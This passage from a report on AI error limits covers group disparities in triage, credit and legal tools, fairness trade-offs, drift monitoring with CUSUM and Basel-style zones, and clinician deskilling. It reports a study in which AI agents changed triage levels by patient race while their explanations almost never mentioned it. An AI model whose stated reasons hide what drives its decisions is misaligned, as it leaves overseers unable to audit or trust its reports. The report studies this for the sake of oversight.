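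The EU's rules mostly require stricter checks where failures are easier to see. Triage software, whose worst failures are the most visible, may need an outside assessment. Credit scoring, whose wrongful refusals are invisible, needs only an assessment by the provider. Legal chatbots for the public need neither, unless a national regulator of lawyers intervenes, as the English one did with Garfield.Law. The threat of fines or damages would do little to fill these gaps without a way to find the errors first, such as lending to a random sample of refused applicants or having lawyers review a random sample of a chatbot's answers.

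## Setting limits when groups face different error rates

A random sample of a chatbot's answers can show its overall error rate but still miss a much higher rate for one small group of users. Whoever sets a limit therefore has to decide whether it applies to the average across all users or to each group separately.

### What an average can hide

Triage errors at Kaiser's 21 hospitals differed by race. These rates come from the counts that Sax and colleagues published.

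| | Visits | Undertriaged | Overtriaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian patients | 590,576 | 3.1% | 27.8% |
| Black patients | 800,984 | 4.0% | 34.6% |
| Hispanic patients | 1,137,459 | 3.3% | 31.0% |
| White patients | 2,336,058 | 3.1% | 26.0% |
| All patients, including other or unknown race | 5,315,176 | 3.3% | 28.9% |

Kaiser's nurses would meet an overall undertriage limit of 3.5%, even though their rate for Black patients was higher than that. If they had undertriaged Black patients only as often as White patients, about 7,100 fewer visits would have started with too low an urgency rating over the five years.

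The nurses made both kinds of error more often with Black patients. If they had simply taken Black patients' symptoms less seriously, undertriage would have gone up but overtriage would have gone down. Higher rates of both suggest that the ratings were a less reliable guide to how ill these patients were.

Sax and colleagues also adjusted for age, sex, hospital, vital signs and other differences between patients. After adjustment, Black patients had an 18% higher risk of undertriage than White patients and a 5% higher risk of overtriage. The unadjusted gaps were 45% and 34% on the same measure, which compares each error with correct triage. The adjustment accounts for most of the overtriage gap but leaves a substantial part of the undertriage gap. A hospital can use adjusted figures to look for causes, but it should apply its limit to the unadjusted rates, because patients are still undertriaged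 when the cause is a bad local hospital.

These figures also depend on how Kaiser's software inferred the correct triage level, which it based on the care each patient received. If doctors gave Black patients less care than they needed, the software would have counted some missed emergencies as correct triage and some correct ratings as overtriage. The true undertriage gap could then be larger than the table shows, and the overtriage gap smaller.

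In *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage*, Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) compared triage ratings, rather than errors, for 249,829 visits to seven hospitals in the northeastern United States by adults with one of five common symptoms. For chest pain, the average level was 2.55 for White patients, 2.62 for Black patients and 2.68 for Hispanic patients, where a lower number is more urgent. If those differences all came from patients placed at level 3 instead of level 2, they would affect 7 in every 100 Black patients and 13 in every 100 Hispanic patients.

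White patients in this study were older, which could justify some of the difference, but most of it remained among patients under 50. Black and Hispanic patients with chest pain also later received more intensive care than White patients did, which is hard to explain if they were less ill.

Similar overall error rates can also hide a gap between groups. In *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026) studied 74,564 visits for behavioural health problems. Nurses undertriaged 8.1% of Hispanic children, 8.3% of Black children and 8.5% of White children. After the researchers adjusted for hospital, age and other factors, however, the odds of undertriage were 46% higher for Hispanic children and 28% higher for Black children than for White children.

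A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose hospital X undertriages 4% of White children and 6% of Hispanic children, and hospital Y undertriages 10% and 14%. If 75% of the White children go to Y but only 30% of the Hispanic children do, the overall rates are 8.5% for White children and 8.4% for Hispanic children, although Hispanic children are undertriaged more often at both hospitals.

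Hoffmann and colleagues also found undertriage in 10.4% of visits by children who preferred Spanish, compared with 8.3% for those who preferred English. Among Kaiser's adult patients, the rate was 3.3% whether or not English was their main language. The two studies covered different patients and defined undertriage differently, which may explain the contrast.

### What tests of AI triage have found

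UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes an experiment by Philip Jarrett and colleagues using emergency records from two American hospitals. They paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival and asked three open-source language models which patient was more likely to deteriorate and should have priority. With neutral records, the models did much better than chance. The researchers then added details about a patient's history or circumstances and checked whether the models' answers changed.

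*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a study that ran 221,556 comparisons. Describing the patient who later got worse as a frequent visitor to the emergency department shifted a model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

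Stigmatising phrases did more damage than neutral ones, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Tone may not explain all of this, because some of the paired phrases also differ in medical content, such as injecting heroin today and being on maintenance therapy for opioid addiction. Whatever the cause, the models missed patients who were about to get worse. Hospitals tend to check error rates by race, sex and age because the law protects those groups, but this experiment is a good reason to check them for frequent visitors and psychiatric patients as well.

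The ChatGPT Health test found no significant effect of race or gender, but it was too small to show that the chatbot treated people equally. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that, in urgent and emergency cases with one right answer, the chatbot undertriaged Black patients in 19 of 112 responses (17.0%) and White patients in 16 of 112 (14.3%). The figures for women and men were also 19 and 16. The results for race are compatible with anything from an 8-point advantage for Black patients to a 14-point disadvantage. The researchers would have needed about 2,900 independent cases for each race to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap as large as the one observed.

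The net difference of three responses equals the gap in a single vignette, the ketoacidosis case with test results, where the chatbot undertriaged four of eight versions with a Black patient and one of eight with a White patient. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time, so the result justifies a larger test but little else.

Checking whether a model treats groups differently requires comparing its decisions, not just reading its explanations. *Disparity Laundering* (2026) tested groups of AI agents that discuss a case before deciding. When only the patient's stated race changed, the agents reached different triage levels in 25 of 360 paired runs with one model and 37 of 360 with another. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026), these shifts almost always made the Black patient's case more urgent. Yet the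 agents mentioned a demographic detail in only 12 of 23,021 explanations, and never in a run that contributed to a difference in triage level.

When a group label changes a model's rating, the change is sometimes noise. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) reports that one model's rating changed in 4.8% of cases when the patient was described as White and in 4.3% when the patient was described as Black. Testers therefore need to compare group labels with each other as well as with no label.

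Tests that change a word in a tidy case description also miss differences in how people describe their symptoms. *AI Triage in Primary Care* warns that language models are very sensitive to dialect and limited English, and that evaluations rarely take this into account. There is also little evidence from real use. Ashour and El-Banna's review of triage technology describes the equity findings as projections that depend on assumptions, not observed outcomes.

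### Noisy credit scores and uneven legal answers

In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that American credit scores predict default less accurately for historically underserved groups, such as minority and low-income borrowers. The main cause was thin credit files, which contain too little information to separate good borrowers from bad ones. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making the scores equally precise for all groups would remove about half the gap in mortgage approval rates.

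Noise in risk estimates can harm a group even if its members are as likely to repay as other applicants. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose estimated risk of default is below 10%, and that 200 of every 1,000 applicants in each group would default.

| | Long credit history | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants scored as low risk | 800, of whom 5% would default | 500, of whom 8% would default |
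| Applicants scored as high risk | 200, of whom 80% would default | 500, of whom 32% would default |
| Defaults avoided, of 200 | 160 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Good borrowers refused, of 800 | 40 (5%) | 340 (42.5%) |

The scores are accurate in the sense that 8% of people with an estimated risk of 8% would default, and the lender catches the same share of defaults in both groups. But it wrongly refuses more than eight times as many good borrowers in the group with short histories as in the other group. The lender sees only the default rates on the loans it makes, which are 8% for people with short histories and 5% for the others, so it might even conclude that people with short histories are riskier.

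Relaxing the threshold for people with short credit histories would be a poor remedy, because 160 of the 500 extra loans would default. The lender would do better to gather more information, such as rent records, that could separate the 340 borrowers who would repay from the 160 who would default.

In legal advice, the best evidence of unequal error rates concerns jurisdiction. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Matthew Dahl and colleagues tested language models on questions about American federal cases. The models gave more false answers about lower courts than about the Supreme Court, and their error rates also varied by region. Those models are now old, but a tenant facing eviction usually deals with a local court whose decisions are seldom published, so a chatbot's error rate on famous cases is likely to be a poor guide to how reliable its help would be for that tenant.

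Error rates may also differ by dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues had language models judge hypothetical defendants from short samples of their speech. The models convicted speakers of African American English more often than speakers of standard American English. Because the study tested judgements about people rather than advice to them, it gives no error rate for legal chatbots. A provider could measure one by putting the same legal questions to its chatbot in several dialects and languages and having lawyers mark the answers without seeing which version produced them.

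### Why the rates cannot all be equal

A health line might want its system to miss the same share of emergencies and raise false alarms at the same rate in every group. It might also want the scores to be calibrated in every group, so that, for example, 10% of the people with a score of 10% have an emergency. When emergencies are more common in some groups than in others, only a perfect system can meet all three goals.

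Suppose 4% of the health line's older callers and 1% of its younger callers have an emergency. The table gives results for 10,000 callers in each age group.

| | Older callers | Younger callers, same error rates | Younger callers, same meaning of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Emergencies caught | 360 (90%) | 90 (90%) | 90 (90%) |
| False alarms | 1,920 (20%) | 1,980 (20%) | 480 (4.8%) |
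| Flagged callers who have an emergency | 15.8% | 4.3% | 15.8% |

With equal error rates, a flagged older caller is almost four times as likely to have an emergency as a flagged younger one. Making the two equally likely, while catching the same share of emergencies, requires cutting the false-alarm rate for younger callers to 4.8%.

Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) derived the general relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*. If p is the base rate and precision is the share of flagged people who are real cases, then:

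false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × sensitivity

If two groups have different values of p but the same precision and sensitivity, their false-alarm rates must differ, unless every flag is correct.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Let y be the average score of a group's real cases and x the average score of everyone else in the group. If the scores are calibrated, the average over the whole group equals its base rate:

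p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

Rearranging gives x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same too, but the right side differs whenever the base rates differ. The only exception is y = 1 and x = 0, when the system gives every real case a score of 100% and everyone else a score of zero.

These proofs settled part of a dispute about COMPAS, software that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as White ones. Its developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates.

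Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that unequal error rates are often harmless. They say a decision-maker should generally apply one threshold to well-estimated risks, and that error rates will then differ because the groups' risks differ. Forcing the rates to match could mean sending a younger caller with a 1% risk to hospital while an older caller with a 3% risk stays at home. This is a strong objection to requiring equal error rates, but it assumes that the system estimates everyone's risk about equally well. In the credit example, the lender applied one threshold to calibrated scores and still refused 42.5% of good borrowers with short histories.

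The proofs rule out equal error rates across groups, but they don't rule out setting a maximum rate for every group. A health line could limit missed emergencies to 10% and false alarms to 20% for every age group. The first and last columns of the table meet both limits, and a flag means the same in both columns.

### Equal rates, ceilings and the worst-served group

Suppose the health line is choosing between four versions of a system that all raise the same number of false alarms. Of every 1,000 emergencies, 900 involve fluent English speakers and 100 involve people who need an interpreter.

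| | English speakers missed, of 900 | Others missed, of 100 | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version P | 45 (5%) | 25 (25%) | 70 |
| Version Q | 90 (10%) | 15 (15%) | 105 |
| Version R | 225 (25%) | 25 (25%) | 250 |
| Version S | 126 (14%) | 12 (12%) | 138 |

A rule that demands equal miss rates selects R, which is no better than P for people who need an interpreter and five times worse for everyone else. The levelling-down objection, associated with Derek Parfit, is that equality seems to have nothing to recommend it when it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many methods for making algorithms fair have this effect in practice.

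A rule that minimises the rate for the worst-served group avoids R and selects S, whose highest rate is 14%. The rule resembles John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. But compared with Q, S misses three fewer people who need an interpreter and 36 more English speakers. Because the rule depends only on the highest rate, it would still select S however many more English speakers were missed, as long as their rate stayed below 15%.

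A ceiling of 15% for every group allows Q and S, and the line can then choose Q because it misses fewer people overall than S. Q still misses 35 more emergencies than P to save ten people in the smaller group, and whoever sets the ceiling should be able to defend that tradeoff. The argument for it is that a one-in-four chance of being missed is too high for people in any group.

A ceiling also allows any gap between groups whose error rates are both below it. The line could investigate large gaps and close them whenever it can do so without harming the other group. This would keep most of the appeal of equality without requiring anyone to choose R.

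### How the four methods treat groups

If a hospital bases an AI's error limit for each group on how well humans triage that group, the group that humans triage worst gets the most lenient limit. On Kaiser's figures, an AI could undertriage 4.0% of visits by Black patients but only 3.1% of visits by White patients. In the Istanbul study of children's triage, Aygun and colleagues found that nurses chose the right level for only 40.3% of children aged two or under, compared with 52.5% to 56.5% in the older age groups. A limit based on the nurses' accuracy would let an AI pass by being right for 41% of the youngest children, which is far too lenient given that ChatGPT 4o was right for 76.9% of them.

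A single overall baseline creates the opposite problem. An AI that undertriaged 4.9% of visits by Black patients and 3.0% of all other visits would have an overall rate just below the nurses' 3.3% but treat Black patients worse than the nurses did. A hospital can prevent both problems by using the nurses' results for the best-served group as the limit for everyone. It should base that limit on the share of each group's emergencies that nurses miss rather than the rate per visit.

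Under ALARP, a small group can be left at high risk because a safeguard's cost is compared with the total harm it prevents. Suppose 500 of the health line's 10,000 callers need an interpreter, and System A misses four of their ten emergencies. Round-the-clock interpreters would cost £1.5 million and prevent two of the four misses. If one in 40 missed emergencies is fatal, that averts 0.05 deaths, worth £113,200 at HSE's value for preventing a death. The cost is 13 times the benefit, so the line could reject the interpreters even with a disproportion factor of 10. If ten times as many callers needed interpreters, with the same risk per caller and the same total cost, the ratio would be 1.3 and the line would have to provide them.

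HSE's upper limits help here because they apply to individuals. The average caller's risk of death is 1 in 20,000, which is tolerable, but for callers who need an interpreter it is 1 in 5,000, twice HSE's limit for the public. HSE did not design that limit for people who are already ill, so a health service would do better to set a maximum miss rate for each group and apply ALARP only to rates below that maximum.

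The result of stakeholder deliberation depends on who takes part and what they are told. A jury of 30 that matches the population will have one or two members from a group that makes up 5% of callers. They can explain what it is like to describe chest pain in a second language, but they cannot outvote the rest. The health line can recruit extra members from groups with high error rates, or hold a separate session for them and publish its conclusions alongside the jury's. It should also give jurors the rates for each group, because jurors who are told only that the overall miss rate is 10% cannot object to a 40% rate for some callers.

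Jurors could also choose a limit without knowing which group is which or which one they would be in. This would reduce self-interest but also remove information that might matter, such as a history of hospitals neglecting one of the groups.

A number fixed by a regulator protects a group only if it applies to that group and someone can test it. Showing that a miss rate is below 5% takes at least 59 emergencies without a miss. For a group that makes up 5% of patients, with a base rate of 2%, the tester would need about 59,000 patients in total:

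59 / (0.05 × 0.02) = 59,000

The larger test, which allows up to four misses in 181 emergencies, would need 181,000. Testing more groups also makes a good system more likely to fail in at least one by chance. A system with a true miss rate of 1% in each of ten groups would pass the larger test in all ten only about two times in three, and would almost never pass the 59-case test in all ten.

Few hospitals see enough patients to compare error rates between groups, but hospitals that use the same system could pool their results. A regulator could also collect extra records of past emergencies from small groups instead of waiting for new cases. Kaiser recorded more than 800,000 visits by Black patients in five years. Where even pooled records are too few, the regulator should publish the uncertainty instead of treating a lack of evidence as a pass.

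### What the law requires

The best-known numerical test of group differences in American law is the four-fifths ratio, which comes from federal hiring guidelines issued in 1978. Officials generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Analysts also apply the ratio to loans. The lender in the example above fails the test because it approves 80% of applicants with long histories and 50% of those with short ones, a ratio of 0.63.

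But the ratio compares approval rates, so it can miss differences in error rates. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, and 800 in each group would repay. If it approves only people who would repay in one group and chooses at random in the other, it wrongly refuses 25% of good borrowers in the first and 40% in the second, yet the ratio is 1.0. The ratio would be even less useful in triage, where older patients should go to hospital more often if they have more emergencies.

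Disparate-impact liability is the part of American discrimination law that best fits this problem. It can make a lender liable for a neutral policy that disproportionately excludes a protected group, unless the policy serves a legitimate business need that the lender could not meet in a less discriminatory way. A borrower does not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate, which suits cases where a model causes the disparity.

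Federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate-impact liability. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes most of the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, proposed removing it from Regulation B, and has since adopted a rollback of the regulation. The FTC stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

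*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation representing the plaintiffs, announced a suit on 29 October over the removal or narrowing of three protections in Regulation B. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

In the meantime, lenders can still face some disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows them, and an agency cannot overturn that ruling by changing its own rules. States can also enforce their own laws. In 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, including that its AI underwriting had a disparate impact.

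The gap is also hard to measure. Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking about an applicant's race, with exceptions such as mortgages, so a car lender has to estimate race from surnames and addresses before it can compare error rates. The EU AI Act makes this easier by allowing providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias.

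The Act's requirement to document accuracy for particular groups will also make gaps between them easier to see once it applies. But it sets no maximum error rate for any group or maximum difference between groups. The provider of version P could report miss rates of 5% for one group and 25% for another and argue that both were appropriate. A hospital that sees those figures before it buys can still apply its own maximum.

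## Keeping a limit when a system slowly gets worse

A system may be within a hospital's maximum error rate when the hospital buys it but exceed that rate two years later. The usual reason is drift, a change over time in a system, its inputs or its setting that alters its error rate. Drift is easy to miss because the software may look the same and each month's results may look much like the last.

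### Four causes of drift

A system can get worse when the people it assesses change. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used model that warns of sepsis, as Finlayson and colleagues (2021) recount in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. Many COVID-19 patients had fevers without the bacterial infections the model was meant to catch, so it raised too many false alarms. Wong and colleagues (2021) found that the share of patients who set off the same model's alerts each day at 24 American hospitals rose from 9% to 21% early in the pandemic. The automated car-loan approvals that Khoei studied got worse at the same time.

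The correct answer can change too. The US Supreme Court abandoned the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions in June 2022, but Lexis+ AI still presented it as the law when Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools in 2024. The product had gone on sale after the ruling, so it was wrong from the start. But a tool that had correctly given the same answer before the ruling would have become wrong without any change to its software.

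A supplier can replace the model behind a service after a buyer has approved it. A law firm with a 2% limit on false citations could have tested and approved the free version of ChatGPT in mid-2024, but by late 2025 its default model was producing false citations at more than three times that limit, according to Liu and colleagues' figures.

The last cause is harder to recognise, because a system's own warnings can change the outcomes that people use to judge it. Suppose 50 patients on a hospital's wards are about to deteriorate, and a system flags 40 of them along with 60 other patients. Its sensitivity is 80%, and 40% of its flags are correct. If staff respond to the flags and prevent 15 of the 40 deteriorations, the records will show only 35 deteriorations, 25 of them flagged. Preventing those 15 makes sensitivity appear to fall to 71% and the share of correct flags to 25%.

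Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied a Kaiser system that warns staff when patients on hospital wards may deteriorate. Patients whose scores crossed the alert threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days where staff acted on the alerts than where nobody saw them. Kaiser could measure this because it introduced the system one hospital at a time, which let it compare similar patients with and without visible alerts. A hospital without such a comparison should at least record what staff did after each alert. Otherwise, patients saved by an alert may look like false alarms, and the hospital may withdraw a useful system or retrain it on records that make the warning signs look harmless.

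### Why monthly comparisons miss a slow rise

Suppose a system has a limit of 3% and just meets it at launch. Its error rate then climbs steadily to 4.5% over 18 months, and reviewers check 500 randomly chosen cases each month. The rate rises by about 0.08 percentage points a month, but chance alone moves the monthly result by much more. The standard error is:

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 500) ≈ 0.0076, or 0.76 points

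The difference between two months is even noisier, with a standard error of about 1.08 points. Quality-control charts commonly raise an alarm at three standard errors, so one month would have to be 3.2 points worse than the last to trigger one. The chance of an alarm at any time in the 18 months is only about 3%, even though the system ends up making 50% more errors.

Comparing each month with the original limit works better, because that limit stays fixed as errors increase. But it then takes at least 27 errors in 500 to trigger the three-standard-error rule, and even in month 18 the chance of finding that many is only about one in five.

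### Adding up the small excesses

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, combines the evidence from many months. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect failing medical AI, recommends it for subtle, gradual changes. For this system it would work as follows:

1. The hospital picks a reference value between the number of errors it expects at the limit (15 in 500) and the number it wants to detect (22.5 in 500). Here it picks 18.
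2. Each month it subtracts 18 from the number of errors found and adds the result to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, the hospital resets it to zero, so that good months cannot offset later bad ones.
4. When the total reaches 10, the hospital investigates.

Here is one plausible set of results, starting from a total of zero after month 6.

| Month | Errors in 500 cases | Errors minus 18 | Running total |
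|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20 | +2 | 2 |
| 8 | 16 | −2 | 0 |
| 9 | 23 | +5 | 5 |
| 10 | 19 | +1 | 6 |
| 11 | 24 | +6 | 12 (alarm) |

No month in the table has 27 errors, and the largest jump between months is 1.4 points, so neither of the simpler rules would have raised an alarm.

The hospital can detect the drift earlier by investigating at a lower total, but it will then have more false alarms.

| Total that triggers an alarm | False alarms if the rate stays at 3% | Typical alarm during the drift |
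|---|---|---|
| 5 | About one every 2 years | Month 7 |
| 10 | About one every 14 years | Month 11 |

If the system handles 10,000 cases a month, waiting from month 7 to month 11 allows about 320 errors above the limit. A false alarm takes up staff time and may lead to a needless suspension. For one system, catching dangerous errors four months sooner seems worth a false alarm every two years. But if a hospital tracked ten groups of patients separately, with 500 audited cases in each, it would have a false alarm about every two and a half months at the lower total, and staff might soon stop taking the alarms seriously. At the higher total, it would have one about every 17 months.

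The reference value is also somewhat lenient. Eighteen errors in 500 is a rate of 3.6%, so a system that settled at 3.4% would typically exceed its limit for about two years before triggering the alarm. A hospital that can't accept this delay needs a lower reference value or a larger audit.

### Finding the errors to count

The calculation assumes that reviewers can find 500 relevant cases and know the right answer to each. If the limit is on missed emergencies and 2% of callers have an emergency, reviewers would have to follow up 25,000 callers a month to find 500. A smaller health line would have to update its total quarterly or pool its cases with other lines. The total should also account for how difficult the cases are, or a bad flu season could look like a failing system. Risk-adjusted versions of CUSUM do this by comparing the number of errors with the number expected for that month's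 patients.

A lender may wait a year or more to see which loans default. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes the same difficulty in medicine, where true outcomes are often late, expensive or missing. It proposes testing separately for changes in the patients and changes in the system's performance. The review of failing medical AI describes a study that tested for the first kind of change, using CUSUM to track how much incoming audio recordings in two COVID-19 datasets differed from earlier ones.

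A change in inputs is a reason to look for errors but doesn't show that there are more of them. A lender might attract younger applicants whom its model scores just as accurately. It is worse when errors rise while the inputs stay the same, because monitoring the inputs alone won't reveal the problem. For example, after a court overturns a precedent, clients keep asking the same questions, but the system might still give answers based on the old law.

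Some organisations use a second AI to grade the first, which makes large audits cheap, but the grader can drift as well. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) gives the example of software that writes up medical appointments. Clinicians might find more and more notes without follow-up instructions while the AI grader's scores stay level. The paper proposes that clinicians check a random sample of notes and that hospitals apply CUSUM to how often the clinicians disagree with the grader. A rise in disagreement would show that someone needed to investigate, though not whether the grader, the note-writing system or the mix of patients had changed.

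### Matching the response to the evidence

An alarm doesn't have to lead straight to withdrawal. Bank regulators have used a graded test since 1996, when the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published its *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"*. The test checks market-risk models, which predict a bank's losses on assets it trades, such as shares and bonds. It doesn't cover models that predict whether borrowers will repay.

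Each day the bank's model gives a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. A day with a larger loss is an "exception", and an accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, roughly a year. The current version, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, has three zones. The multiplier in the table helps determine how much capital the bank must hold against trading losses.

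| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Supervisor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | Usually none |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | More capital, and questions about the model |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | More capital, or a ban on using the model |

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why a single threshold is not enough. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 12.8% of models that produce three times as many exceptions as they should. With a threshold of ten, they would accept nearly all the accurate models but also 77.9% of those inaccurate models. The amber zone lets supervisors ask for more evidence, and the extra capital protects the bank in the meantime.

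A hospital could use the same probabilities for its monthly audit of 500 cases. With a limit of 3%, 0 to 21 errors would be green, 22 to 30 amber, and 31 or more red. A system exactly at the limit would be amber about once every 20 months, so one amber month should lead to questions rather than suspension. A CUSUM alarm should also count as amber, even if every recent month was green.

In amber, a hospital could add safeguards where a bank adds capital. A health line could have nurses ring back more of the callers who scored just below the threshold, double the audit, and ask the provider whether it had changed anything. It could also copy two of Basel's stricter rules. Banks must document and explain every exception, and a day with missing figures counts as an exception. If a missing patient outcome also counted as an exception, a hospital could not improve its results by losing track of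 the patients it sent home.

Even a red result does not always justify switching the system off. If System A's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss 40 of every 200 emergencies instead of 20, but nurses who catch 66% would miss 68. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* similarly argues that disabling AI that blocks unsafe outputs or routes urgent cases may remove a safeguard, so the hospital should check the fallback beforehand. The health line should know how well its nurses do without the AI before it has to rely on them.

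### When the human baseline falls

Those nurses may be out of practice. If people get worse at a task after AI takes over part of it, a limit on the AI's failure rate that is based on their current performance will loosen without anyone deciding to loosen it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the tool was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterward. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

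Critics doubt that AI caused all of this. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so tiredness or shorter appointments could explain the drop. Osmani also questions whether doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill within three months. Allan Tucker notes that the department went through major changes during the study. Budzyń and colleagues later described their work as "hypothesis-generating", and a before-and-after comparison can't support much more than that.

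A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors before, during and after they used AI. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
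| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, though, the confidence interval includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a growth, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill. Three of the six experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

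The two studies may also both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital planning to give up its AI, but if the AI failed without warning, the hospital might have to rely on doctors whose skills hadn't yet recovered.

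Whatever its cause, the drop in Poland shows why a hospital should keep its original baseline. An AI that found adenomas in 25% of examinations would fall short of the doctors' earlier rate of 28.4% but exceed their later rate of 22.4%. Budzyń and colleagues also warn that AI could look better than it is in randomised trials if the doctors working without it are out of practice.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published reply to the Polish study, are less worried. They argue that doctors may simply be moving their attention to other parts of the task, which is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails. They recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular work or simulation with the AI off. Separate audits are worth having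 even if deskilling proves to be rare, because the hospital needs the figure for unaided staff before it can decide whether switching the AI off is safe.

### Keeping the other limits up to date

ALARP already requires an organisation to keep reviewing its risks, so if a system drifts, the organisation may have to adopt a safeguard it properly rejected before. The health line rejected the doctors' video review when 14 emergencies per 10,000 callers were still missed after the nurse call-back and the review would have cost 11.8 times the value of the deaths it would avert. If drift raised the 14 to 21 and the doctors still caught half of them, the ratio would fall to about 7.9, below the highest of HSE's rules of thumb. But the line would learn this only if it kept counting missed emergencies, and an organisation that stops counting can sincerely believe it has done everything reasonable.

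A limit that comes from a citizens' jury can become outdated even if the system's error rate never changes. Jurors choose among the results available at the time, and a 90% catch rate may look poor once another system catches 97% with the same number of false alarms. The ratio behind their choice should last longer, but it can change too, for instance if hospitals become so crowded that needless arrivals endanger other patients. The authority should therefore give the limit an expiry date, and recall a jury sooner if the harm from either error changes a lot. Nobody appears to have reconvened a jury on AI errors to see how quickly its views changed, so any interval, such as five years, would be a guess.

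A limit set by a regulator stays fixed as a system gets worse, but it constrains the system only if somebody has to retest the system and act on a failure. Under Levy and Perl's certification scheme, for example, a retest against the same limit either confirms or invalidates the original certificate. Without compulsory retests, a system could pass at a miss rate of 1%, drift to 5% and remain certified.

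A good system will eventually fail a pass-or-fail retest by chance. The test that allows four misses in 181 emergencies passes a system with a true miss rate of 2% about 70% of the time. If that system had to pass every year for four years, its chance of passing all four tests would be only 24% (0.7⁴), even though its true miss rate stayed well below the 5% limit. A regulator could require larger samples, or treat a first failure as a warning and order an immediate second test. It should set that procedure in advance, or providers will ask for another test whenever they fail.

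### What the monitoring rules require

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written plan. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that deployers must monitor the system too. A provider that finds its system no longer meets the Act's requirements must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A deployer with reason to think a system presents a serious risk must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. None of these duties specifies how many cases to audit or how large a rise in errors should trigger action.

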